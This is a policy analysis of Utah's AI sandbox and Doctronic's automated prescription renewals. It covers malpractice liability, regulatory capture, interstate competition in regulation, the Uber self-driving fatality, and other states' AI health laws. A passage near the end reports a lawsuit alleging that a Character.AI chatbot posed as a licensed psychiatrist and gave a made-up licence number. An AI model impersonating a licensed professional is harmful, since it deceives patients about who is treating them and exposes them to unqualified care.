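As Nonalgorithmic describes the draft, its ban on waiving malpractice liability applies to the state's agreement with the company but not to the company's terms of service. Doctronic might therefore still require the man to go to arbitration and limit his award to what its insurance covers. The AI office says its agreements prohibit companies from "broadly" disclaiming liability to users, but a cap on awards may not count as a broad disclaimer. Legislators could close this gap by stating that no contract with a patient may limit malpractice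 claims.

### Whether liability would deter useful systems

The main objection to stricter liability comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which writes in *Policy Work* that when the law is unclear, careful companies "price in the worst case" and cautious professionals avoid tools that could help people. The draft would make the law clearer, but its definition of control is so broad that it might cover a hospital that configured a system or a technology company that hosted it. Either could have to pay for the whole injury, so some hospitals and companies would probably refuse to take part.

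The cost could also be high for the companies. If one renewal in 10,000 caused a $300,000 injury for which the company was liable, the average cost would be $30 per renewal, compared with Doctronic's $4 fee. At one in 100,000, the cost would be $3. The pilot's few hundred completed renewals are too few to show which rate is closer to the truth, so a cautious insurer might charge for the higher one even if the AI were much safer. The company could then raise its price or send more patients to doctors, which would reduce the access the pilot is supposed to improve.

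But limiting liability leaves patients to pay for their injuries, even though the company knows more about the software and can do more to make it safer. If a $4 service causes an average of $30 in injuries, its low price is misleading, and patients might be better off with the $39 doctor's visit that Doctronic also offers. Holding the company liable gives it a reason to find out how often the AI makes serious mistakes and to drop the drugs involved in most of them.

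This argument is strong but incomplete, because companies pay for the harm they cause but aren't paid for all the good they do. If easier renewals prevent strokes, Doctronic still earns only its fees. Full liability could therefore discourage a service that helps more people than it hurts. But doctors face the same problem, and Utah still lets patients sue them. If the state thinks automated renewals deserve extra help, it could openly subsidise the companies' insurance instead of leaving injured patients to bear the cost.

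The draft might also limit some of the largest awards. Utah caps compensation for pain and other noneconomic losses in malpractice cases at $450,000, according to Ezel's legal template, *Utah Medical Malpractice Settlement Agreement and Release*. A company legally treated as a health care provider could probably rely on that cap too, though it would still owe the full cost of a patient's medical care and lost earnings.

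Even some strong supporters of autonomous AI accept that companies should be liable. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) argues that defining liability and insurance requirements gives investors certainty. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the September version of the institute's model bill gives an AI service a provider-patient relationship with any patient whom it treats and who relies on it. The institute also wants to make autonomous AI much easier to license, which is good evidence that easier licensing and clear liability can go together.

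## Regulatory capture by companies and by professions

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or dishonest officials. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, and one of his examples was occupational licensing. His theory gives reason to suspect both that Utah is serving the companies it admits to its prescribing pilots and that the doctors who object are protecting their own work. The state's medical board came close to accusing Utah of serving companies in April 2026, when it wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to have clinicians review proposals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

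### How a company could gain influence

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists its three jobs as observing and learning, protecting the public, and fostering innovation. These jobs are usually compatible, because a product that injures patients also discourages investment in similar products. They conflict when a company asks for looser limits or when officials must decide whether to stop a popular pilot. The office's *Call for Reviewers* (2026), which invited clinicians to assess proposals, mentions only innovation, describing the office's statutory mission as facilitating responsible AI innovation.

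An agency making an ordinary rule typically publishes a draft that applies to a whole industry and invites comments. In the sandbox, officials negotiate with one company at a time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it may approach a company first. The company writes a short proposal, then a longer one, usually 20 to 50 pages, and works with officials to draft the section of the contract that sets out its legal relief. Outside experts review the longer proposal, but patients and competitors have no role in the negotiation. By the end, officials have put a lot of work into the product and may be reluctant to refuse it.

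Once the pilot starts, the company sends data to the office and meets officials every month. The office also expects the company to publish a quarterly report on the pilot's phase, the rate at which human reviewers disagreed with the AI, and the kinds of cases involved. The company therefore writes much of the public account of its own performance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, "We do not take a company's word for what its product does." But in its three-month update on Doctronic, the office reported that the scope of data collection had been "adjusted by mutual agreement". It would collect data on safety first and on economic and public-health effects later. That order may have been sensible, but Doctronic had a say in what evidence the state collected about it, and the data that could show whether the service helped anyone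 were postponed. The update did not specify who had proposed the change.

A public launch can then tie officials' reputations to the company's success. Utah announced a "groundbreaking partnership" with Doctronic, and Government Technology reported that Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, praised the "supportive environment for companies like Doctronic AI". The medical board objected three months later. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that the state replied that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". That may have been true while doctors approved every renewal, but the AI office said at about the same time that it was too early for firm conclusions.

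Busse's department contains the AI office and the Division of Professional Licensing. Both must consent to a waiver, which is supposed to stop the AI office from setting aside licensing rules on its own. The check is weaker than it looks because both agencies answer to the same executive director, who publicly welcomed the pilot.

Companies can also use a regulator's decision in their marketing, as Payactiv did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's approval. Utah repeatedly says that its agreements are not endorsements, but customers are more likely to remember the word "partnership" than the disclaimer.

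### Allen's critique and the case for close contact

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, has argued since 2019 that financial sandboxes make capture more likely. A regulator that gets most of its information from an industry tends to adopt that industry's worldview, which scholars call cognitive capture. Complicated technology makes this worse because officials who don't understand a product can't easily challenge its maker's claims. Allen adds that in a sandbox the regulator has also chosen the firm and is partly responsible for its success, so the regulator may become a "cheerleader" and be reluctant to share bad news about "its" firms with other regulators.

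Allen's best example is Canada, where regulators kept special rules for cryptocurrency platforms after the platforms left the sandbox. The platforms still could not comply with securities law, and enforcing it would in practice have closed businesses with many customers and employees. Utah could face similar pressure when Doctronic reaches the three-year limit, especially if thousands of patients rely on it by then. But Utah's waiver ends by law, so the legislature or the licensing agency would have to act openly to keep the service running.

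In the Canadian case, regulators favoured firms, but it is less clear that the firms caused this. Doug Sarro, whose research Allen draws on, suggests that the regulators wanted to seem friendly to innovation, which officials can want without any pressure from a company.

Skerry (2026) warned of corporate capture "as the regulator becomes the student" in a Public Citizen fact sheet, *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services, Fintech, and AI*. It relies almost entirely on Allen's article, so it adds little independent evidence.

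The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, sees the same closeness as an advantage. He argues that working together teaches both regulators and companies, and leads to rules that balance innovation with public safety. Regulators who stay at a distance often learn about new products from lobbyists and companies' own publicity. In Utah, applicants must provide a demonstration or a test version that officials can try to break, which gives officials information a company might not have volunteered.

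Allen replies that regulators can learn from informal conversations with companies without relaxing any rules, though such conversations can't show how patients will use a product. Allen also recommends that regulators develop their own technical expertise and consult independent researchers and consumer groups. That advice fits Ringe's argument, because close contact with companies is most dangerous when officials hear from nobody else. Utah's AI office now consults outside clinicians and a working group established by the medical board.

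### Closed meetings and a model law

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of state legislators and businesses that drafts model bills, offers states a sandbox law covering every industry. Its *Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act* exempts meetings to review applications from open-meetings laws, on the grounds that public discussion could reveal trade secrets or harm the applicant financially. A state could protect trade secrets by closing only part of a meeting, but ALEC's exemption also lets officials discuss the risks to consumers in private.

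The model act creates an 11-member advisory committee with six business representatives, three members from regulatory agencies and two legislators. Business therefore has a majority, and consumers have no reserved seat. The agency that normally regulates the product has 30 days to report on an application, with one extension of five business days. If it misses the deadline, the sandbox's director must assume the agency does not object, so an understaffed agency could consent to a risky test without considering it.

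But the act also contains protections. An agency can veto an application if it objects in time and explains why approval would create a substantial risk to health or safety. No waiver may stop an injured consumer from seeking restitution, and companies must report harm. If a competitor is already in the sandbox, officials must count that in the applicant's favour, which makes it harder for one firm to keep a privileged position.

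Much of the act's wording matches the Utah Legislature's 2021 statute for its general sandbox. Both, for example, require the sandbox office to "act as a liaison between private businesses and applicable agencies". The shared wording does not show who copied whom. In H.B. 243, the Utah Legislature (2022) moved away from the secrecy in ALEC's version by opening the general sandbox's advisory committee meetings to the public and requiring the state to publish information about the programme.

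Neither law governs Doctronic, because the AI office runs a separate programme under its own statute. That programme publishes its signed agreements and redacted proposals, but only after the main decisions have been made.

### When professionals regulate their competitors

Doctors and lawyers have a financial reason to oppose a sandbox. Licensing boards need people who understand the work, so states usually fill them with practitioners, who may lose income if the board lets in new competitors.

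The leading case is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Hygienists elected one, and the governor appointed one to represent consumers. Around 2003, people without dental licences began whitening teeth in salons and shopping malls for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices rather than injuries. The board then sent at least 47 official letters telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, and it encouraged shopping malls to evict them. State law did not specify whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry, and no official outside the board reviewed the letters.

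The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found that the board had illegally suppressed competition. The board argued that federal antitrust law did not apply to it because it was a state agency. The Supreme Court disagreed, by six votes to three. A board controlled by people active in the profession it regulates is immune only if it is carrying out a clear state policy to limit competition and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be a competitor in the same market.

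The Court did not need to find that the dentists had acted in bad faith. "Dual allegiances are not always apparent to an actor", Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, called the majority's test for capture crude and pointed out that an agency can be captured even if none of its members works in the industry. His point also applies to an AI office with no one from an AI company on its staff.

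The Texas Medical Board soon faced a similar challenge. In 2015 it adopted a rule that would generally have required an in-person examination before a doctor could prescribe for a new patient. Teladoc, a telehealth company, sued under antitrust law, and a federal judge blocked the rule while the case continued. The dispute ended after Texas legislators rewrote the state's telehealth law in 2017.

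Utah's medical board has done nothing comparable. It asked officials to suspend Doctronic's pilot, and they refused. Federal antitrust law generally allows people to ask the government for a decision that would help them against a competitor. But if the board could veto pilots itself, another state official would have to review each veto on its merits to preserve the board's antitrust immunity, because most of its members are doctors.

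The case therefore raises a problem with part of Public Citizen's (2026) 13 May letter to the AI office. The group argued that the office knows technology policy but does not license doctors, so it should leave questions of medical practice and patient safety to the board. Doctors do know more about what a safe renewal requires. But if the state deferred whenever the board wanted to exclude a competitor, nobody independent would check whether the danger was real.

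Public Citizen's other requests would be useful no matter who made the final decision. It asked for records of when clinicians overrule the AI, decision logs that investigators can use, clear disclosure to patients, an end to terms such as "AI doctor" that suggest the software is licensed, and state coordination with federal regulators. In its letter, Public Citizen warned against letting technology officials override medical experts, but it did not accuse the AI office of serving Doctronic.

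Some evidence suggests that the medical board's objection was more than self-interest. The board wrote about missed side effects and outdated treatment, whereas North Carolina's dentists had complained mostly about prices. The board's two public members joined the unanimous vote to ratify the letter, and Public Citizen, which does not compete with Doctronic, reached the same conclusion. Doctors in the United States usually can't bill for a renewal without a visit, so losing renewals would cost them little directly, although they might lose some of the visits that expiring prescriptions bring in.

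Nolla Health's acne service competes more directly with doctors because it could replace appointments they charge for. It starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The board's working group comments on proposals before approval, so it can spot dangers early, but it could also argue for conditions that would make a rival too expensive to run. Officials should ask for the clinical evidence behind each condition, and should also ask the company for evidence that the condition is unnecessary.

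The same conflict arises in law. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a free-market think tank in Utah, blames overregulation for part of the gap between people who need legal help and those who provide it. Antitrust law is less of a remedy here, because courts treat a state supreme court's own decisions about regulating lawyers as acts of the state. When the Utah Supreme Court moved its legal sandbox under the state bar, it kept the final say over who could enter. That probably protects the arrangement from an antitrust claim, even though the bar still has a conflict of interest.

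### Looking for signs of capture

Some signs of capture are visible from outside. The programmes compare as follows:

| Sign | Finance | Utah's legal sandbox | Utah's medical AI pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The FCA accepted about a quarter of applicants | No count readily available, because the office took down its archive | No count in the AI office's FAQ |
| Conditions added after launch | No count in the FCA's evaluations | Client surveys, higher fees for small providers and narrower entry rules | A longer first phase for Doctronic and two drugs removed |
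| Terminations | The Bureau ended two approvals early, both at the company's request | Providers that did not meet the new access rule had to leave | None mentioned in the FAQ |
| Publication of bad results | British firms need not explain failed tests publicly | The office published complaints, then removed the reports | The state published disagreements and security weaknesses, but journalists obtained later figures |
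| Staff moves | Not tracked in the FCA's evaluations | The first director later co-wrote studies of the sandbox | A sponsor of the AI law now heads economic development |
| Lobbying and drafting | No comparable record of who drafted the rules | Feedback behind the 2023 changes came mostly from the bar | The AI office helps draft bills, but no lobbying totals appear in the pilot's published record |

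A high refusal rate is weak evidence of a regulator's independence. The FCA turned down most applicants, but usually because they did not need its help or their products were not new. When an international network of financial regulators tried a "global sandbox" in 2020, only nine of 38 applicants passed the assessment, and two reached live testing. The numbers were low mainly because applicants had to satisfy the rules of every country where they wanted to test, which was difficult. Utah's AI office had roughly 40 proposals in June. It could help outsiders judge its independence by publishing how many of them it eventually refused, and why.

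Conditions added after launch are better evidence about capture, because they can cost a company money. Utah extended Doctronic's first phase, removed two drugs, and persuaded the company to drop its malpractice disclaimer. A fully captured regulator would be unlikely to do these things. But most of them followed public criticism, so they don't show what officials would have done without outside scrutiny.

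The state's record on publication is uneven. The AI office published results unfavourable to Doctronic, including the 9 per cent rate at which its doctors raised queries. The office has disclosed less about its first pilot, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page says the company must report regularly on performance, safety and outcomes, but gives no results.

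Jefferson Moss, who co-sponsored the law that created Utah's AI office, now runs the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity and co-chairs a state AI task force, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Announces Pro-Human AI Task Force Members* (2026). His move differs from the usual kind, in which an official takes a job at a regulated company, and it does not suggest that a company rewarded him. His career does show how closely the state links regulating AI with attracting AI businesses.

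Companies in the sandbox also have an official way to influence permanent law. The AI office must consult businesses and other stakeholders about regulatory proposals. In 2024, it told legislators that it was "iterating on legislative language" and had worked to win broad support, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024). In its annual report to the office, each participant may request a change in the law along with an extension of its pilot. Sandboxes exist partly to gather such requests, since companies know which rules cause problems. But officials could base the new law on one company's data and wishes.

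### Whether any of this amounts to capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has proposed a demanding standard for proving regulatory capture. Anyone who alleges it should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry intended and caused the change. A conflict of interest or a closed meeting makes capture easier but does not prove it by this standard.

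The evidence falls well short of showing that companies have captured Utah's AI office. Its director, Zach Boyd, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic's proposal was interesting as a public health problem and as a way to use health workers efficiently, which are legitimate reasons to test it. The office's November 2026 draft would also let patients sue companies for malpractice as if the companies were health care providers, and a captured agency would be unlikely to propose that. The strongest evidence of capture is that the state launched the pilot without consulting the medical board and approved more companies before Doctronic had finished its first phase. Ambition or impatience could explain both decisions just as well.

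In finance, the Bureau pressed Payactiv over the company's public statements and would not rush its review of Upstart's new model, so neither company got everything it wanted. The FCA's record is harder to judge. It publicises how much money its firms raise but has published little about what happened to their customers. This suggests that the FCA pays more attention to firms than to customers, but it does not prove that the firms caused that emphasis.

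Utah's legal sandbox comes closest to meeting Carpenter's standard for capture, with lawyers as the suspected captors. The court created the programme to widen access to legal help, then shrank it after feedback that came mostly from the bar, without evidence that clients of the excluded providers had suffered more harm. But the programme was also short of money, and the court's focus on underserved people had an obvious public purpose. The bar clearly had influence, but the record does not show how much the court would have cut without it.

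## Whether state waivers start a race to the bottom

Even a regulator that industry has not captured may set weak rules if most of the people those rules endanger live in other states. The host state gains the fees, jobs and publicity, while customers elsewhere suffer much of the harm. Other states may then weaken their own rules to win the business back. Utah's prescribing pilots do not fit this pattern well because their patients must be in Utah, but Delaware's plan for companies run by AI could fit it much better.

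### A simple model

Suppose a state gains *b* in jobs, fees and useful services from hosting a company on lax terms. The company's product causes total harm *h*, and a share *s* of that harm falls on the state's residents. If officials consider only their own residents, they accept the company when *b* is greater than *s* × *h*.

Suppose *b* is $4 million and *h* is $10 million. If all the harm stays in the state (*s* = 1), officials refuse, because residents would lose $10 million to gain $4 million. If only a fifth of it stays (*s* = 0.2), officials accept, because residents lose $2 million to gain $4 million, although the country as a whole is $6 million worse off. Officials accept whenever *s* is below 0.4.

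A race to the bottom also requires states to compete for the company. Suppose there are five identical states, and the company will sell its product in all five whichever one hosts it. The product does harm of 2 to each state's residents, but hosting now brings in only 1. A state would refuse if it were the only possible host. But if its officials expect another state to accept, their residents will suffer the harm anyway, and hosting at least earns them 1. Every state therefore has the same reason to accept, even though together they lose 10 and gain 1. The company can also demand laxer terms by threatening to choose another state.

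Officials can make the same mistake when all the harm stays in their own state. Some harm appears only after they have left office. Patients may blame other harm on their illness, and some of the people hurt may have little political influence. If officials count only 30 per cent of a harm of 10, they weigh 3 against a benefit of 4 and grant the waiver. They would do so even without competition from other states, so this is not a race to the bottom. Better monitoring helps in this case, whereas national minimum standards help when states export harm.

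### States as laboratories

The rival view is that states learn from each other's experiments. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". In the model's terms, he assumed that *s* = 1. The experiment in that case was a restriction, an Oklahoma law requiring a licence to make and sell ice.

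The race-to-the-bottom model leaves out what other states learn. If Utah finds that automated prescription renewals are safe, the other 49 states can use that result without having put a patient at risk. The legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in 1980 that this gives politicians a reason to wait for someone else to experiment, so there may be too few experiments rather than too many. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) argues that the country as a whole also has an interest, because America's technical lead in AI matters for growth only if people can use the technology.

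States might also compete by offering supervision that people trust. Legal scholars have had a similar debate about company law for decades. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of attracting companies by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter, then a law professor at Yale, replied that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose home state let managers exploit them, so lax rules would drive companies away.

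Winter's argument holds only if customers can recognise weak protection. Professional investors sometimes can, but a patient paying $4 for a prescription renewal usually can't. Hospitals, insurers and regulators in other states are better able to judge, and a company that wants their business or approval may prefer a strict sandbox. Acceptance into the FCA's sandbox helped British firms raise money, and it presumably would have helped less if the FCA had accepted everyone.

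### How credit card lenders exported their home states' rules

In the 1970s, Minnesota capped interest on bank credit cards at 12 per cent. First National Bank of Omaha offered cards to Minnesotans at up to 18 per cent, which Nebraska allowed. A Minneapolis competitor sued, and in *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha Service Corp.* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that federal law let a national bank charge customers in any state the interest rate its home state allowed. Justice William Brennan recognised that this could weaken other states' limits, but wrote that the objection was "better addressed to the wisdom of Congress".

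In 1980 South Dakota removed its cap on interest rates, and Citibank soon moved its card business there from New York. Delaware lifted its own limits in 1981 and attracted several other large lenders. The state still advertises the results. Choose Delaware's *Banking modernization legislation strengthens Delaware's leadership in financial services* (2026) presented a new package of banking laws as building on the state's "40-year legacy" in the industry.

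South Dakota had about 690,000 of the country's 226 million people in 1980. If cardholders were spread evenly across the population, *s* was about 0.003, and the state had a selfish reason to refuse only if the harm was more than about 300 times the benefit. The state's voters later took a stricter view of local lending. In 2016 they capped interest at 36 per cent for payday lenders and similar businesses, but not for banks.

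It is less clear how much harm the card lenders did. Inflation was so high around 1980 that banks could pay more to borrow money than some states let them charge, and lifting the caps on interest rates gave more people access to credit. In a 1998 paper, Diane Ellis of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation linked this expansion to riskier lending and more personal bankruptcies. The episode is good evidence that one state's rules can displace another's, but weaker evidence that borrowers were worse off overall.

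It also depended on a federal law that let a bank apply its home state's rules in other states. Medicine has no equivalent, because a doctor generally needs permission from the state where the patient is. Doctronic's pilot serves only people in Utah, so nearly all the injuries would happen there. People outside Utah would still bear some of the cost, because the federal Medicare programme pays for many older patients' hospital care.

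### Self-driving cars in Arizona

California began requiring permits for self-driving tests in 2014. Companies had to use trained drivers, hold $5 million in insurance or other financial security, and report crashes and how often drivers took control. In 2015, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support testing, and the state required no special permit.

In December 2016, Uber started offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. California revoked the registrations of the 16 cars, and Uber sent them by lorry to Arizona, where the rules were more lenient. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, advertised the difference, welcoming the cars with "open arms and wide open roads" and criticising California's bureaucracy.

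On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her nearly six seconds before the collision. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and was relying on the safety driver to intervene, but the driver was looking at a phone.

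The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety culture and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing the risks, including inattentive drivers, and have independent experts evaluate the plan before any test began.

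The people most at risk from Arizona's approach were on its own roads, so the approach can't be explained by harm falling on other states. Officials seem to have underestimated the danger at home, and competition with California probably made it easier to do so. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. But the state did not adopt California's model, and a 2021 law still relies heavily on companies certifying that their vehicles meet the requirements.

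Oversight elsewhere has become stricter in some respects. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, although regulators relaxed parts of it in 2025. Texas, which had required no permit, passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get state authorisation before running driverless commercial services. California's permits did not prevent a serious injury in October 2023, when a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits after concluding that the company had withheld footage.

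The safety data have also improved. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They estimated that the cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The researchers work for Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the crash data against the reports that federal regulators require. But in December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after cars in Austin had illegally passed stopped school buses.

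Waymo opened its first fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, so Arizona's openness probably helped produce this evidence. That supports the laboratory view but doesn't justify the terms on which Uber tested. The researchers also had tens of millions of miles of experience and a reasonable estimate of how human drivers would have done, while prescribing pilots lack the equivalent of either.

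### The state sandboxes compared

Of these five states, only Utah and Texas have an AI sandbox in force. *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*, from ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, also lists Delaware as having adopted one, but a 2025 resolution there only ordered officials to draft a bill. Wyoming has sandboxes for financial and medical products but none specifically for AI. Arizona's entries and Wyoming's terms come from programmes those states designed before the current wave of AI products.

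| State | Scope | Longest test | Rules that still apply | Reporting | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | AI in any field where a state rule is an obstacle | 12 months, plus two extensions of 12 | Every rule the agreement does not modify | Monthly reports and state audits | Five current health pilots |
| Texas | AI in any sector, without the usual state licence | 36 months, plus extensions for good cause | State bans on certain AI uses, and every rule not waived | Quarterly | None publicly reported |
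| Delaware (draft) | Companies run by AI agents | Programme ends after 30 months | Criminal and consumer law, and liability for damages | Periodic reports and prompt notice of adverse events | None |
| Arizona | Financial products | Two years | Consumer-fraud law | Records open to the attorney general | About ten companies in the first two years |
| Wyoming | Financial and medical products | Two years, plus one | Criminal and consumer law | Records open to the state | No medical AI pilot publicly reported |

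As written, Texas's program looks the most generous. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) bars the attorney general and state agencies from punishing a participant for breaking a waived rule during the test. It sets no maximum on extensions. But it does not allow waivers of the state's bans on uses such as encouraging self-harm, and the agency that would normally regulate the product must approve the test.

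Texas applicants must also prove that they comply with "any applicable federal artificial intelligence laws and regulations". Utah's statute has no such requirement. If Texas officials decided that this phrase covered the FDA's rules on medical software, a company like Doctronic might have to settle its status under those rules before it could enter the state's sandbox.

The Texas programme has been slow to start. The state has to design it in consultation with a new AI council, and appointments to the council were still pending in August 2026, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The six agencies in that headline are using a separate sandbox for the government's own systems. The law firm Ogletree notes that one of the council's jobs is to look for regulatory capture, including undue influence by technology companies. Utah's statute lacks this useful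 safeguard, but the Texas council can't provide it until it has members.

### Delaware's companies run by AI

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft bill that would create a new kind of company, managed day to day by an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own). The company's single owner would have to supply enough capital but would not otherwise be responsible for its debts, except in cases such as fraud. Legislators will probably consider the bill in 2027.

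John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez made the case for Delaware's proposal in Fortune. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading work on the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, who would chair the committee that admits participants. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) warns that if the United States does not offer such businesses a careful and accountable home, "the activity will migrate offshore". The five identical states reason the same way, that the harm will happen anyway and so hosting seems better than refusing. This argument may be correct, since supervised AI companies could well be safer than anonymous ones abroad, but a state could use it to defend almost any terms.

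Delaware also has a strong financial reason to believe it. More than two million companies have their legal home there, and their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" when the investor Mark Cuban wrote in April that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent.

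How much harm Delaware could export depends on where these companies may do business. The draft describes the sandbox as giving access to the market "in this State". If officials enforced that as a geographic limit, *s* would be close to 1. If the companies could trade nationwide, as ordinary Delaware companies do, *s* would be about 0.003, because Delaware has roughly 0.3 per cent of the country's population, about the same share as South Dakota had in 1980. States ordinarily respect the limited liability of companies formed elsewhere, so the owner's protection could apply in other states too, much as the banks' interest rates did.

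The draft has serious protections. Companies would have to keep logs and report adverse events, and any agency could veto an exemption from the rules it enforces. But the secretary of state's staff would have only ten business days to review an application and consult those agencies. Committee members would have to keep companies' records confidential, and nobody could challenge the committee's decisions under the state's administrative procedures law.

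The plan probably won't bring AI doctors to Delaware soon. A law that took effect there in April 2026 forbids licensing a nonhuman entity as a physician, physician assistant or nurse, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Exempting an AI from needing a licence is not quite the same as licensing it, so an exemption could conflict with the law. The licensing agency could prevent that by refusing its consent.

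### Whether companies choose lenient states

Texas offers a longer first term than Utah and asks for fewer reports, but Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* found no publicly reported activity in the Texas sandbox. This suggests that companies are not simply seeking the loosest terms. Doctronic could not have chosen Texas at the start, because it signed with Utah in October 2025, before the Texas law took effect in January 2026. But Legion Health, August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness all joined Utah's programme after the Texas law took effect.

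Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company picked Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox" and officials who were collaborative and "really data-driven". This is limited evidence that trust attracts business, because a company would be unlikely to admit that it had looked for weak rules. Utah's main advantage may have been an office ready to negotiate, since a signed agreement there is more useful to a start-up than generous terms in a programme that is not yet working.

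Doctronic has also talked to regulators outside Utah, in Arizona, according to Matt Pavelle, its co-chief executive, who mentioned Texas and Wyoming as states with similar programmes. In Arizona the company would need some form of permission other than the state's finance sandbox, because state programmes for financial AI are not open to health companies, according to Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*.

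Other states are interested in following Utah, but few have done so, and if there is a race, it is a slow one. Seven states introduced bills for AI sandboxes or similar relief in the first half of 2026, and only Connecticut's passed. It requires officials to produce a plan by January 2028, but not to start admitting companies. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have gone further by creating a board to license autonomous AI providers, with two-year provisional licences for testing. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reported that lawmakers had advanced them, but both legislatures finished their 2026 sessions without passing either. In Virginia, a bill for a sandbox covering every industry had already failed in the state's budget process, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services.

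### Whether Utah's terms have loosened

In 2026, the Utah Legislature loosened the state's statute by raising the maximum test length to three years, which matches Texas's initial limit. Legislators may have wanted to keep up with Texas, or they may equally have realised that one or two years was too short to test a medical product, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

The agreements mostly became stricter. Utah lengthened Doctronic's first phase and removed two drugs. Legion faces tighter limits than Doctronic. Its patients must be stable, have an existing treatment plan with a psychiatrist and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. In October 2026 the state announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). If Utah were cutting protections to attract companies, later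 entrants should have received easier terms than Doctronic did in 2025.

The tasks have become riskier, however. In less than a year, Utah went from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it diagnose acne and issue first prescriptions, and Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss to Doctronic's formulary. A state can weaken protection by approving more dangerous uses, even as it improves the conditions for each one. So far the pressure to approve riskier uses seems to come from companies' proposals and Utah's own ambitions, because no other state offers a working alternative.

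### States that restrict AI in care

Many states are moving in the opposite direction from Utah. By the end of July 2026, 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care, according to Manatt Health, and much of that legislation requires disclosure, human review or limits on what chatbots may do. Six states passed seven laws on AI in clinical care.

Illinois set the pattern for several other states in August 2025, when it barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions without a licensed professional's review. Therapists there may still use AI for administrative and supporting work. Colorado and Maine passed similar laws in 2026. Vermont now lets mental health professionals use AI only if they review and approve the services it helps provide.

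In May 2026 Pennsylvania used an older law to sue Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbots, for practising medicine without authorisation after one of its chatbots allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. The facts are very different for Doctronic, which tells patients that they are dealing with AI. But Utah's waiver protects Doctronic from claims based on the same legal theory, that a company can practise medicine illegally through its software.

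These laws are evidence against a general race to the bottom, since states that feared losing AI companies would be reluctant to pass them. But they mostly concern therapy and chatbots, where reports of harm to teenagers have made strict rules popular. A state might ban AI therapists and still welcome software that renews prescriptions for blood pressure tablets. Utah restricts how mental health chatbots use people's personal information, but it has also given Legion a waiver to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs.

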